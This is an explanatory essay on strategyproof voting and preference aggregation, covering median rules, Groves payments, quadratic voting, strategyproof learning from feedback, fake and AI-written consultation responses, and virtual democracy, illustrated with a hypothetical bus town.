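The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with two voters, Ann and Bob, and a strategyproof rule for choosing among A, B and C. Once Ann has submitted her ranking, Bob can still obtain certain plans by varying his own. Call these plans Bob's menu. The rule must give Bob his favourite plan on the menu, since otherwise he would submit whatever ranking produces it. Similar reasoning shows that a plan both of them rank first must win, and that the menu depends only on which plan Ann ranks first. The rest takes three steps:

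1. The menu always includes Ann's favourite, because Bob can rank it first too.
2. The menu cannot contain exactly two plans. Suppose it contains A and B when Ann ranks A first. If Ann's true ranking is A, C, B and Bob's is C, B, A, then Bob gets B. Ann could have ranked C first, in which case C would have won, and she prefers C to B. So the menu contains either Ann's favourite alone or all three plans.
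3. The menu cannot be of one kind for some of Ann's rankings and of the other kind for the rest. Suppose it contains only A when she ranks A first, but all three plans when she ranks B first. If her true ranking is B, A, C and Bob wants C, then C wins. Ann would have done better to rank A first.

Ann decides everything if the menu always contains only her favourite plan, and Bob decides everything if it always contains all three plans. The argument extends to any number of voters.

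The third condition suggests a simple solution: letting people choose between only two plans, which makes majority voting strategyproof. But this gives the power to whoever picks the two plans, and councillors who shortlist A and B have already ruled out the plan with the highest total.

### Why a learned formula raises the stakes

A dishonest answer about value weights can affect every decision a formula makes, whereas a dishonest vote on the bus plans affects only one. If analysts had averaged the weights in the American lung exercise so that all six groups counted equally, each of the ten or so members of the general public would have had 1/60 of the total influence. By rating urgency at 9 against each of the other five criteria, one of them could give it a weight of 9/14, or 64%. If their honest weight was 18%, urgency's average weight would rise by about 0.8 percentage points. That could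 change who is offered a lung first in a close case, and the weights adopted in 2023 stayed in force for three years. The lung committee adjusted the weights by hand, which limited this danger.

Patients filling in such a form may not know which weights will help them in five years, so they have little reason to misreport. A hospital that treats many urgent patients has more reason to, because it knows which weights favour it and would benefit from them for as long as the formula is used.

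*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how one person can mislead a system that learns weights. In a bus version of the example, resident 1 values only frequent buses and resident 2 values only late ones. Plan X provides half a unit of each, and plan Y provides three-quarters of a unit of frequency and no late buses. X has the higher total, 1 compared with 0.75. But if resident 1 pretends to dislike late buses as much as resident 2 likes them, their opinions on late buses cancel out, so the system gives weight only to frequency and picks Y. Resident 1 gains a quarter of a unit and resident 2 loses half a unit.

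A person can also exaggerate about a feature that nobody really cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this can make one existing learning method perform almost arbitrarily badly, even if only one participant answers strategically.

### The median rule

Some rules are strategyproof because people's preferences have a particular shape. Suppose five residents want the last bus to leave at 22:00, 23:00, midnight, 01:00 and 02:00, and each likes a time less the further it is from their favourite. The average and the median are both midnight. If the council uses the average, the resident who wants 02:00 can claim to want 06:00 and move the last bus to 00:48. If it uses the median, the same claim leaves the last bus at midnight. The resident can move the median only by naming a time before midnight, which makes the last bus earlier.

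The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules can meet all the other conditions of the theorem when preferences have this shape. The proof above fails here because it needs someone who ranks the plans A, C, B, and nobody in the bus town does.

The median rule ignores how much people care. With the plans ordered from daytime to night, the median resident's favourite is A, so the council gets honest answers and builds A, which has the lowest total.

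Median shares of a budget can also fail to add up to 100%. If one resident wants to spend everything on daytime buses, another on night buses and a third on shelters, the median share for each is zero. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes a family of rules that solve this by adding artificial votes, called phantoms. With three residents, the council could add four phantoms to each item, at 0, t, 2t and 3t, and raise t until the medians add up to 100%. The seven votes on each item are then 0, 0, 0, t, 2t, 3t and 100%, so the median is t, and each item gets a third of the money.

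These rules are strategyproof if people judge a budget only by how many pounds in total it differs from the one they wanted. According to *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023), the result depends crucially on this assumption. It implies that a night worker would mind a £1,000 cut to night buses no more than a £1,000 cut to shelters, which is hard to believe if they need the bus to get home.

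### Making people pay for their influence

Groves payment schemes, named after the economist Theodore Groves, keep the information about how strongly people feel. In one version, the council asks people how much money each option is worth to them and picks the option with the highest total. Anyone whose answer changes the result then pays what the change costs everybody else.

Suppose Ann values a daytime bus £30 more than a night bus, Bob values it £20 more, and Cem values the night bus £60 more. The night bus wins by £60 to £50. Without Cem, the daytime bus would have won and Ann and Bob would have been £50 better off in total, so Cem pays £50 and is still £10 ahead. If Ann had claimed £45, the daytime bus would have won by £65 to £60. But she would have paid £40, Cem's £60 loss minus Bob's £20 gain, for something worth £30 to her.

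Ann and Bob can defeat the scheme by working together. If each claims £100, the daytime bus wins by £200 to £60. It would still win with only one of their claims, so neither pays anything. The scheme also measures stakes in money, so a hospital cleaner may offer only £20 for a bus that matters more to her than a £200 parking space matters to a richer neighbour.

Several research groups have designed payments of this kind for training AI systems, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments based on learned preferences can also be unreliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated a quantity much like Cem's £50 for their participants, measuring how much including one person's answers changes the welfare of each of the others. They estimated it twice, using random halves of each person's answers. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for choices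 about kidneys but only 0.08 for the Moral Machine dilemmas, so a bill based on the Moral Machine estimates would be close to random.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting replaces money with tokens. Casting v votes takes v² tokens, so one vote takes 1 token and five take 25. After v votes, the next one takes about 2v more tokens. If people add votes until the next one is no longer worth the tokens, the number they cast is proportional to their stake.

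This works as intended if people value the tokens they keep. In a vote between A and C, a night worker with a stake of 0.80 would buy more than five times as many votes as a rider with a stake of 0.15, and C would win easily. If the tokens have no other use, everyone spends them all. With 100 tokens each, every resident casts ten votes, and the result is again a headcount of 55 to 45.

Councils therefore need to put several questions on one ballot. Suppose the town also votes on library hours. The night workers have stakes of 0.80 in the buses and 0.60 in the library, while the riders have stakes of 0.15 and 0.20. If each vote is equally likely to matter on either question, a night worker does best with eight votes on buses and six on the library (64 + 36 = 100 tokens), and a rider does best with six on buses and eight on the library. The right plan, C, beats A by only 360 votes to 330, although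 the night workers' combined stake in the buses is more than four times the riders'. The margin is narrow because the ballot only shows how much each person cares about buses compared with libraries, so it can't be used to compare how much different people care.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019. They had about $40 million to spend on bills that would have cost more than $120 million. The year before, each member had chosen 15 bills, which according to The Colorado Sun produced a "big blob" of bills with similar support. This time, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and a bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports.

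The votes were advisory, and party leaders still had a large say in what got funded. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, received few votes. Chris Hansen, the representative who introduced the system, thought his colleagues had rightly chosen not to spend tokens on bills that would pass anyway. If so, they voted strategically, and the totals understated support for both proposals.

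Members can also trade votes. A lawmaker who cares about only one bill can give it ten votes by spending all their tokens on it. If two such lawmakers agree to support each other's bills, each can cast seven votes for each bill, so both bills get 14. Hansen acknowledged that lobbying continued, though he hoped that voting in private had reduced it.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, an account by the foundation that promotes the method, describes further votes in 2021, 2022 and 2023, including one by Senate Republicans. The secrecy of the Democrats' votes led to a lawsuit, and in January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that it broke the state's open meetings law, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. They may keep using the system if they publish each member's votes. Publication lets voters hold their representatives to account, but it also lets a lobbyist or a vote-trading partner check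 that a lawmaker kept a promise. A council polling residents could keep the ballots secret, since residents don't answer to anyone for their votes.

### Drawing one ballot at random

Random dictatorship is much simpler. The council draws one ballot at random and adopts the choice marked on it. A resident's answer matters only if the council draws it, and in that case an honest answer gets them what they want. This avoids the theorem's result because no particular person always decides the outcome.

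In the bus town, A has a 55% chance and C a 45% chance. The expected total is 0.55 × 22 + 0.45 × 49.75 = 34.5, or 69% of the best possible. That is better than majority voting, which always picks A. But the town makes this decision once, and residents may not accept a lottery as the reason for their bus service. Gibbard thought the method left too much to chance.

A lottery is easier to defend when software decides thousands of small cases, because good and bad luck average out. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare random dictatorship would lose compared with the utilitarian optimum, measuring welfare as the improvement over choosing at random. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for answers from chatbots, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for the Moral Machine dilemmas. It was smaller where majorities were larger.

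The loss has no limit in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, much as in the bus town. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their data. In the kidney and food cases, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favour and differed on how much.

They also prove that any rule is strategyproof if it decides each case by a vote that counts only which side each person takes, and if extra support for a side never hurts that side. Exaggerating how strongly one feels then has no effect. The result requires each person's utility to be a weighted sum of an option's features. Such a rule again ignores how strongly people feel.

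They find that a standard system trained on pooled comparisons can belong to this family. On average it has the same effect as asking one randomly chosen participant about each case, and it becomes strategyproof if people answer without mistakes. Yet the fitted scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate. The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system will face the same two-way choices that people answered, and will vary its answers at random. A council that uses the scores to pick one winner from a list is in effect using the Borda count, which gives people the same incentives to misreport.

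### Rules that are hard to manipulate

Designers can also accept that a rule is open to manipulation and make it difficult to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that under some voting rules, working out which dishonest ballot would succeed can take an impractical amount of computation. To manipulate the result, voters also need to know a good deal about how others will vote.

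Harrison and McDaniel tested this idea in a 2008 experiment with the Kemeny rule, which picks the overall ranking that conflicts least with people's rankings of each pair of options. They concluded that the rule is hard enough to manipulate in practice that people have reason to answer honestly.

The protection is weak when the list is short. A resident of the bus town could try all six possible rankings of the three plans on paper. It is also weak against an organised group with software and a poll of its neighbours. A council can make manipulation harder by not publishing running totals while the vote is open. With a long list, few residents could check the Kemeny result themselves, so they would have to trust whoever computed it.

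### Strategyproof learning from feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof learning method (one that nobody can gain by misleading) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of participants. For 100 people, that is 1%. They prove this from the theorem above. A strategyproof method must act either like a dictatorship or like a choice between two fixed options. A dictatorship does badly if everyone else disagrees with the dictator, and a choice between two options does badly if nobody wants either.

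Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, therefore settles for being approximately strategyproof. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

1. Use each person's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give to every feature of an option.
2. Put a margin of error around each person's estimates.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across people, for every combination of weights within those margins.
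4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Because the method uses medians, a person gains little by claiming extreme weights. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons each person makes, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The limit also depends on whether the comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies, since a lie could result in any of them being chosen.

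Leaving aside smaller factors, the method's loss of welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of participants. If a council goes from 100 participants to 400, the first term halves, but each person has to answer 16 times as many questions to keep the second from growing.

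The limits on what any rule can achieve apply directly to public ballots, because the proof treats the learning problem as an election. The remedy applies less well because it assumes that the system can set every feature independently, whereas a council with a fixed budget can run more night buses only by cutting something else. It also needs many answers from each person, linked to that person, and most people fill in a consultation form once.

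A further difficulty is that the guarantee on welfare relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which doesn't happen when the population is lopsided. Suppose the system learns how much each resident of the bus town gains if the council builds C instead of A. The night workers gain 0.80 and the riders lose 0.15, so the average is 0.28 but the median is −0.15. Both figures would be the same in a town of 100,000 with the same mix of residents.

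### How often people misreport

Researchers can rarely count dishonest answers in a real consultation, because they don't know what the honest answers would have been. Inconsistent answers don't prove dishonesty. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions, although they had nothing to gain from doing so.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested these incentives in a laboratory by having people divide a budget between projects. In theory, people should give extreme answers if the organisers take the average, and often give sincere ones if they use a suitably adjusted median. Under the average, participants did exaggerate as predicted when the best strategy was easy to spot. The results for the median were more mixed, which shows that a rule that rewards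 honest answers doesn't guarantee them.

Public trials of quadratic voting provide some indirect evidence about whether people vote strategically. None of the 41 Colorado lawmakers put all 100 tokens on one bill. That is weak evidence of honesty, because each extra vote on a bill takes more tokens than the last, which discourages even strategic voters from concentrating their votes. In a 2023 poll on local spending in Harlem, around 18% of participants left some tokens unspent, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*. Those voters gave up influence for nothing, which a strategic voter would not do. The organisers suspected that some had not understood the system, even though a warning appeared before anyone submitted a ballot with unspent tokens.

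These findings fit the view that misreporting depends on what people know. Colorado's lawmakers knew which bills were safe and seem to have used that knowledge, while many Harlem residents were still learning how the ballot worked. A council should therefore worry more about organised respondents who understand its scoring than about the average resident.

How much misreporting a decision can withstand also matters. In the bus town, C still wins if 32 of the 55 riders exaggerate, as long as the night workers are honest. A council could estimate the share of riders who exaggerate with a small experiment. It would tell half of a random sample that it will add up their points, and the other half that it will use their points only for research. If 50% of the riders in the first group give A everything, compared with 10% in the second, about 40% are probably exaggerating, which is well short of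 the 60% needed to change the result.

### Lying and lobbying

Strategic behaviour can be dishonest in different ways. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call manipulation sincere when a person votes for a compromise that they prefer to the likely winner. The night workers did this when they moved B above C. Their rankings were false, but the town also gained, because B has a higher total than A.

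People can lobby without saying anything false, by stating a view they really hold and selecting the facts that support it. A taxi firm can truthfully point out that night buses cost more per passenger than daytime ones, and leave out the fares it would lose to them. A night worker can describe the walk home from the hospital without mentioning that a colleague offers lifts twice a week.

Strategyproof rules don't prevent lobbying, because they take people's preferences as given and lobbyists try to change them. If the taxi firm persuades the riders that plan C would mean higher fares, the riders will vote honestly but be misinformed. The rules also don't apply to free text. When software counts themes, a respondent who lists ten genuine concerns adds to ten totals, while one who explains a single concern adds to one. A trade association with paid staff can easily write the longer response,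 even without organising a template campaign.

Here the council can instead check factual claims before relying on them, ask respondents to declare their interests, and invite the other side to reply. It can also count how many respondents favour each plan, so that a longer letter isn't treated as more support.

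## What if responses are fake or mass-produced?

A trade association that sends one long letter under its own name leaves the council in no doubt about who wrote it. The taxi firm could instead submit hundreds of short objections to plan C that seem to come from residents. Suspicious responses can come about in four ways:

- One person poses as many, using invented names or other people's.
- A program fills in the form automatically, perhaps thousands of times.
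- Real people send text that a campaign wrote for them.
- Real people write their own responses with the help of AI.

Posing as many people or submitting responses automatically is fraudulent because it adds respondents who don't exist or never took part. Using a template or a chatbot changes only who chose the words, and a resident who sends a standard letter may agree with everything in it.

Official categories don't always follow these distinctions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, addresses three kinds of comment in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). "Computer-generated" could describe both the thousandth form submitted by a program and a letter that one resident wrote with a chatbot, although a council should ignore the first and read the second.

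### The British vaping consultation of 2023

From October to December 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on tobacco sales and youth vaping. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that bots sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. The department analysed the other 27,921. Among those who answered the question about restricting disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed with restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know.

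The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the case in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they calculate that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response.

The attack used far more fake responses than it needed to reverse the apparent result. The 81.3% implies that about 26,700 of the remaining respondents answered the question, so supporters outnumbered opponents by about 16,500. If the department had missed more than about 18% of the fakes, opponents would have seemed to be ahead.

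The fakes were easy to catch because they were crude. None contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. The department says the data did not fit the route a person takes through the form, and that many copies came in quick succession from a few internet addresses. A more careful attacker could avoid all of these signs, and Maani told *The Guardian* that we don't know about the fakes we can't catch.

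Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's flagging because the department refused to release the technical data and gave them only the content of the answers. Still, opponents would really have been ahead only if more than about 18% of the flagged responses, or roughly 16,500, were genuine. That is hard to believe, since at least a few of 16,500 real people would have written a comment or answered a fourth question.

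Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think their number and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign, and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before, but they do not attribute this one to anybody. Some news reports went beyond the evidence by attributing the responses to AI, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*. The study doesn't identify the technology, and a simple script can tick three boxes without any AI.

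The responses left after removing the fakes were still unrepresentative. People aged 35 to 54 sent 48% of the individual responses but make up 26% of the population.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In a much larger case six years earlier, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, in *New York Attorney General*).

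| Who submitted the fakes | Number | Position on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired by a broadband industry campaign | over 8.5 million | Repeal |
| One 19-year-old student | over 7.7 million | Keep |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | Keep |

The student used both automated software and false names, so a single person can commit both kinds of fraud. The industry campaign spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment. It hired lead generators, which are companies that collect people's details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and said the people had agreed to take part. One company used details from a data breach.

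The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) lists settlements totaling $615,000 for three more.

The fake comments on the two sides nearly cancelled out, so they gave neither side a large lead, but they hid what real people thought. A study by the research group Emprata tried to avoid this problem by counting only unique comments. It found 1.77 million against repeal and 24,000 in favour, according to International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate*, but the FCC repealed the rules. The broadband industry's lobbying group had paid for the study, which makes a result so unfavourable to the industry more credible. But a unique comment can be fake, and Emprata's method left out every real person who had sent a form letter.

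### Real people using a campaign's words

Australia's medicines regulator consulted on stricter vaping rules and received 1,405 submissions from people who said they used e-cigarettes. Michelle Jongenelis of the University of Melbourne read them all and found that 370, or 26%, contained text from the template of an industry-led campaign. Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that the main objection in the study was that the industry could put its case through vapers without declaring its interest.

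That is a good reason to treat the template's arguments as the industry's, but not to delete the 370 vapers' responses, because the vapers may well have opposed the rules before anyone sent them a template. Free Press, an American group that campaigns for net neutrality, similarly urged agencies in 2021 not to treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones.

Ignoring form letters can also hurt one side more than the other. In 2026 the American government proposed new rules for federal grants. Tech Policy Press found that 6% of about 51,000 published comments supported the proposal, and that nearly nine in ten of those came from a single form letter. About one in eight opposing comments came from a form letter. Without form letters, support would fall to about 1%. Opponents had a large majority either way, but in a closer contest, ignoring form letters could change which side seemed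 to be ahead.

### AI-written responses

Campaigns can now give each supporter a differently worded response to send. When the European Commission consulted on stricter tobacco rules in 2026, Philip Morris put posters with QR codes in tobacco shops. The codes led to a tool that asked customers multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person response for them to send. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes an investigation in which the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through an AI detector. About 30% of all the responses appeared to be AI-written, as did 71% of the responses from the Netherlands.

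These figures don't show how many responses were fake. A detector classifies a text by its style, which doesn't show whether the sender agrees with the text, or whether it came from Philip Morris's tool or from a chatbot the sender used independently. In the Netherlands, people sent just over 700 texts through the tool.

The stronger complaint is that the tool favoured one side. Eunews (2026) reports that most of its suggested talking points opposed tighter rules or warned of illicit trade, and Dutch lung specialists said it gave no help to people who supported the rules. Philip Morris denied steering anyone and said it had used AI only to make the texts readable. The Dutch advertising watchdog has since reprimanded the company for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, but the reprimand does not settle whether the responses were sincere. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026),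 a Dutch parliamentary motion, states that British American Tobacco used a similar tool.

There is less evidence about planning authorities. A *Guardian* report from November 2026, which Syzov (2026) published in Ukrainian, lists objections to planning applications among tasks that took real effort before chatbots. In the same report, a caseworker for a Labour member of parliament estimates that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Her estimate is an impression of one office, but it fits the reports of heavier workloads from local authorities and courts.

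AI can also help a night worker who struggles with written English explain to the council why the last bus matters. If the council discarded every response that sounded AI-written, it would lose the views of people whom consultations already tend to miss.

### Telling a bot from a campaign

In July 2026, the share of comments supporting a proposed American rule on gun purchase forms rose from 5.1% to 54% within 72 hours. The rule would make transgender buyers state the sex they were assigned at birth. Assigned Media's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* reports that 2,072 comments, nearly all of the support, followed one formula: a phrase such as "I applaud", a word of praise such as "commonsense", a synonym for "policy" and sometimes a closing phrase.

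People who adapt a template add sentences, make typing errors and prefer some versions to others. These comments had perfectly regular punctuation, and apart from the first few, each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times. These counts, which imply about 14 openings, are too even for random choice, although Assigned Media compares the process to rolling dice. If a program had chosen at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 12, so it more likely used the openings in turn.

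Assigned Media concedes that real people could have used a text generator supplied by a campaign. But if the generator had assigned versions at random, the number of comments using each version would have varied more. If it had assigned them in turn, nearly everyone would have had to submit their comment to produce such even numbers. Fraud is therefore more likely, though only the people named on the comments could confirm it.

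Campaigners had much weaker evidence when they attacked a European Commission consultation on taxing vapes and nicotine pouches. Most of its 18,480 responses opposed the tax. Impact Unfiltered, a tobacco control consultancy, said thousands used terms created by the industry, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". A Commission official said some responses had probably been coordinated and did not necessarily represent individual views.

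Clearing the Air, a website about harm reduction, then analysed the published responses with language models. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* reports that the site found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. Each of the two phrases appeared in fewer than 1,500 responses, whereas Impact Unfiltered had claimed more than 6,000. Respondents had needed an account with an email address and two-factor verification.

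Both sides had a stake. According to The Critic, Impact Unfiltered's two employees came through an internship funded by Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire who opposes nicotine. Clearing the Air has urged consumers to respond to a European tobacco consultation. The Critic's article is also an opinion piece against the tax.

Clearing the Air's analysis is good evidence against crude bots, but it could miss software that words every response differently. Still, there was very little evidence for the accusation, because vapers have their own reasons to write about harm reduction. Both sides agree there was some coordination. Retailers and consumers shared the link and urged people to respond, which is ordinary campaigning. Impact Unfiltered still suggested that the Commission disregard the results, which would have meant ignoring thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

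### Why counting fails when identities are free

If a rule treats all responses alike and lets a large enough group outvote everyone else, anyone who can freely create fake respondents can always get the result they want by creating enough of them. Majority voting, the Borda count and adding up scores all have this weakness. In the bus town, C leads A by 27.75 points if everyone scores the plans honestly, so 28 invented residents who give A their whole point would make A win.

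Fake responses can still change the result under rules that discourage exaggeration. Under the median rule, the resident who wanted the last bus at 02:00 could not make it later by naming a more extreme time. But four invented neighbours who also ask for 02:00 would move the median from midnight to 02:00. Under quadratic voting, people can gain extra votes if they can split their tokens between identities. One person with 100 tokens can cast ten votes, but could cast 100 by giving one token to each of 100 invented people.

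Reweighting can make fake responses more powerful, because a fake respondent can claim to belong to whichever group the council has heard from least. In the earlier example, only five of the 45 night workers responded, and counting each of them nine times moved C into first place. If the taxi firm adds three invented night workers who give A everything, the eight responses get a weight of 45/8 each, and A wins by 38.9 to 36.3.

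On regulations.gov, the American government's comment website, anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to its public total. People could therefore inflate the count without inventing names. In July 2026, presentofcoding (2026) raised the total for one consultation from 310 to over a million with a single submission. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that a widely reported figure of 500,000 comments on the grants rule was almost certainly inflated. The government has since closed the loophole.

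Fraud is worthwhile when the fakes cost less in total than the result is worth to the buyer. At 49 cents each, the 16,500 responses that would have tied the British vaping question would have cost about $8,000, and the 28 in the bus town about $14. Small consultations are the cheapest to swing, and a few dozen fakes are much harder to notice than 90,835. Most consultations are small. DutchNews reports that 97% of European consultations like the one on tobacco rules attract fewer than 1,000 responses.

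### Comparing the defences

A public body can make fakes more expensive, remove them afterwards or stop relying on the count.

| Defence | Cost to the public body | What gets past it | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation, or a puzzle meant to stop programs | Low | People who open many accounts, and capable software | People who find websites difficult |
| Limit on responses per internet connection | Low | Senders who use many connections | People who share a connection |
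| Proof of identity or address | High | Stolen identities | People without documents, or afraid to give their names |
| Duplicate detection | Low | Text that AI has reworded | Real people who send a template |
| Random sample from a list of addresses | Moderate | Very little, since a fake can't invite itself | People missing from the list |
| Weighing arguments instead of numbers | High, in staff time | Invented facts and experiences | People who struggle to argue in writing |

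Commenting on the vaping case, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos said that anything that blocks bots also makes it harder for real people to respond. In the bus town, six night workers might respond from the same hospital computer during one tea break, all ticking C and writing nothing. A filter that looks for identical answers from one connection would delete all six responses. The council can reduce this risk by publishing results with and without the flagged responses, and by contacting a few of the people whose responses were flagged to ask whether they sent them.

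Identity checks establish who sent a response, so a campaign of real people passes them easily. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would require agencies to verify as far as possible that a human being submitted each comment. A customer who pressed "send" on a text from Philip Morris's tool would meet that test. The bill deals separately with comments whose substance is mainly computer-generated, and would leave each agency to set its own policy on them within central guidance.

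Asking respondents to declare their interests takes little effort, but it relies on them to answer honestly. The British vaping consultation required everyone to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents did. The department summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry, which had a more direct interest in disposable vapes.

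Duplicate detection works best when officials use it to group comments without deleting them. The bill would let agencies publish one copy of a mass comment along with the number of people who sent it. Campaigns can also do the grouping themselves. The conservation group Ducks Unlimited filed a petition with 100,277 signatures as a single comment on a wetlands rule, Outdoor Life reports. This saves officials a lot of reading, but they have to trust the organisation's count. A reader who replied to presentofcoding's post suggested accepting bulk submissions only from organisations that give a tax number.

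Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law already requires agencies to consider the substance of comments but not their volume. Extra copies of an argument therefore add nothing to the case for or against a rule. Officials still have to find the new arguments among the copies, and the number of comments published on regulations.gov rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025.

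However, an argument does not show how many people would gain or lose, which a council needs to know to estimate total welfare. The council could therefore use the open consultation to collect reasons and survey a random sample of addresses to estimate numbers. The taxi firm can't control which households are surveyed, however many objections it sends.

Fake responses can still contain false reasons, some of which are easier to check than others. The council can check a claim that the last bus leaves before the hospital shift ends by asking the hospital, without knowing who made the claim. But if someone writes that they are frightened of walking home at two in the morning, the council has to find out whether that person exists.

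## Can a model of the voters decide on their behalf?

The taxi firm's invented residents have no views for the council to learn, but the council could openly model each real resident. It would fit a statistical model to that person's answers and use it to predict what they would choose in new cases. Counting the predictions as votes is called virtual democracy. It suits organisations that make too many small decisions to hold a real vote on each.

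### How virtual democracy works

Suppose the bus town has to decide every week how to use its spare buses. Virtual democracy would take four steps:

1. Residents choose between pairs of sample cases, such as two extra daytime trips or one extra night trip.
2. Software fits a model to each resident's choices, usually a random utility model in which an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features.
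3. When a new case comes up, each model ranks the options.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings.

In a hypothetical example, the models give a daytime rider 2 points for each extra daytime trip and 1 for each extra night trip, and give a night worker 0 and 4. One week the choice is between three daytime trips and a mix of two daytime trips and one night trip. The three daytime trips score 6 for each rider and 0 for each night worker, while the mix scores 5 and 4. With 55 riders and 45 night workers, the three daytime trips win a majority vote of the models, but the mix has the higher total utility, 455 to 330. Using the models means residents don't have to vote every week, but the council still has to choose between majority vote and total utility.

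### One model for 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and colleagues built the largest early system of this kind using data from the Moral Machine website. Visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios varied in the number and type of people or pets at risk, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The data contain 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, about 14 each.

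A car cannot consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model. They prove that the Borda count and most other common voting rules, applied to this summary, all accept the option it scores highest. But averaging the weights already amounts to using the utilitarian rule, because it gives the average of everyone's utilities, assuming everybody answers with the same amount of random error. In the bus town, such an average would pick plan C, whereas the Borda count on the residents' own rankings picks A.

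In 3,000 test cases, the summary agreed with the Borda count across the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure only the error introduced by averaging the models. Nobody could check whether the individual models matched the people, because the 1.3 million never voted on the test cases. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The Moral Machine models were each built from only 14 comparisons, so many were probably poor, though the researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people.

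### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public judgments a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers used the public's priorities only to choose between tied sets.

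The researchers first asked 100 online workers which traits should count. Eighty named age as a trait that should count and ten named it as one that should not, though the question had used age as an example. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers chose between the patients in every pair. They picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

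Freedman and colleagues fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, so their system models the voters as a group, not individually. The top patient scored 1 and the runner-up 0.24, which does not mean that saving the first is worth four times as much. To see whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The two sets of scores can rank pairs of patients differently. Under the original scores, saving the top and bottom patients (1.003) beats saving two patients like the runner-up (0.47), but under the evenly spaced scores, saving the two runners-up is better (1.998 to 1.993). Even so, the simulated exchange matched almost the same kinds of patients with either set.

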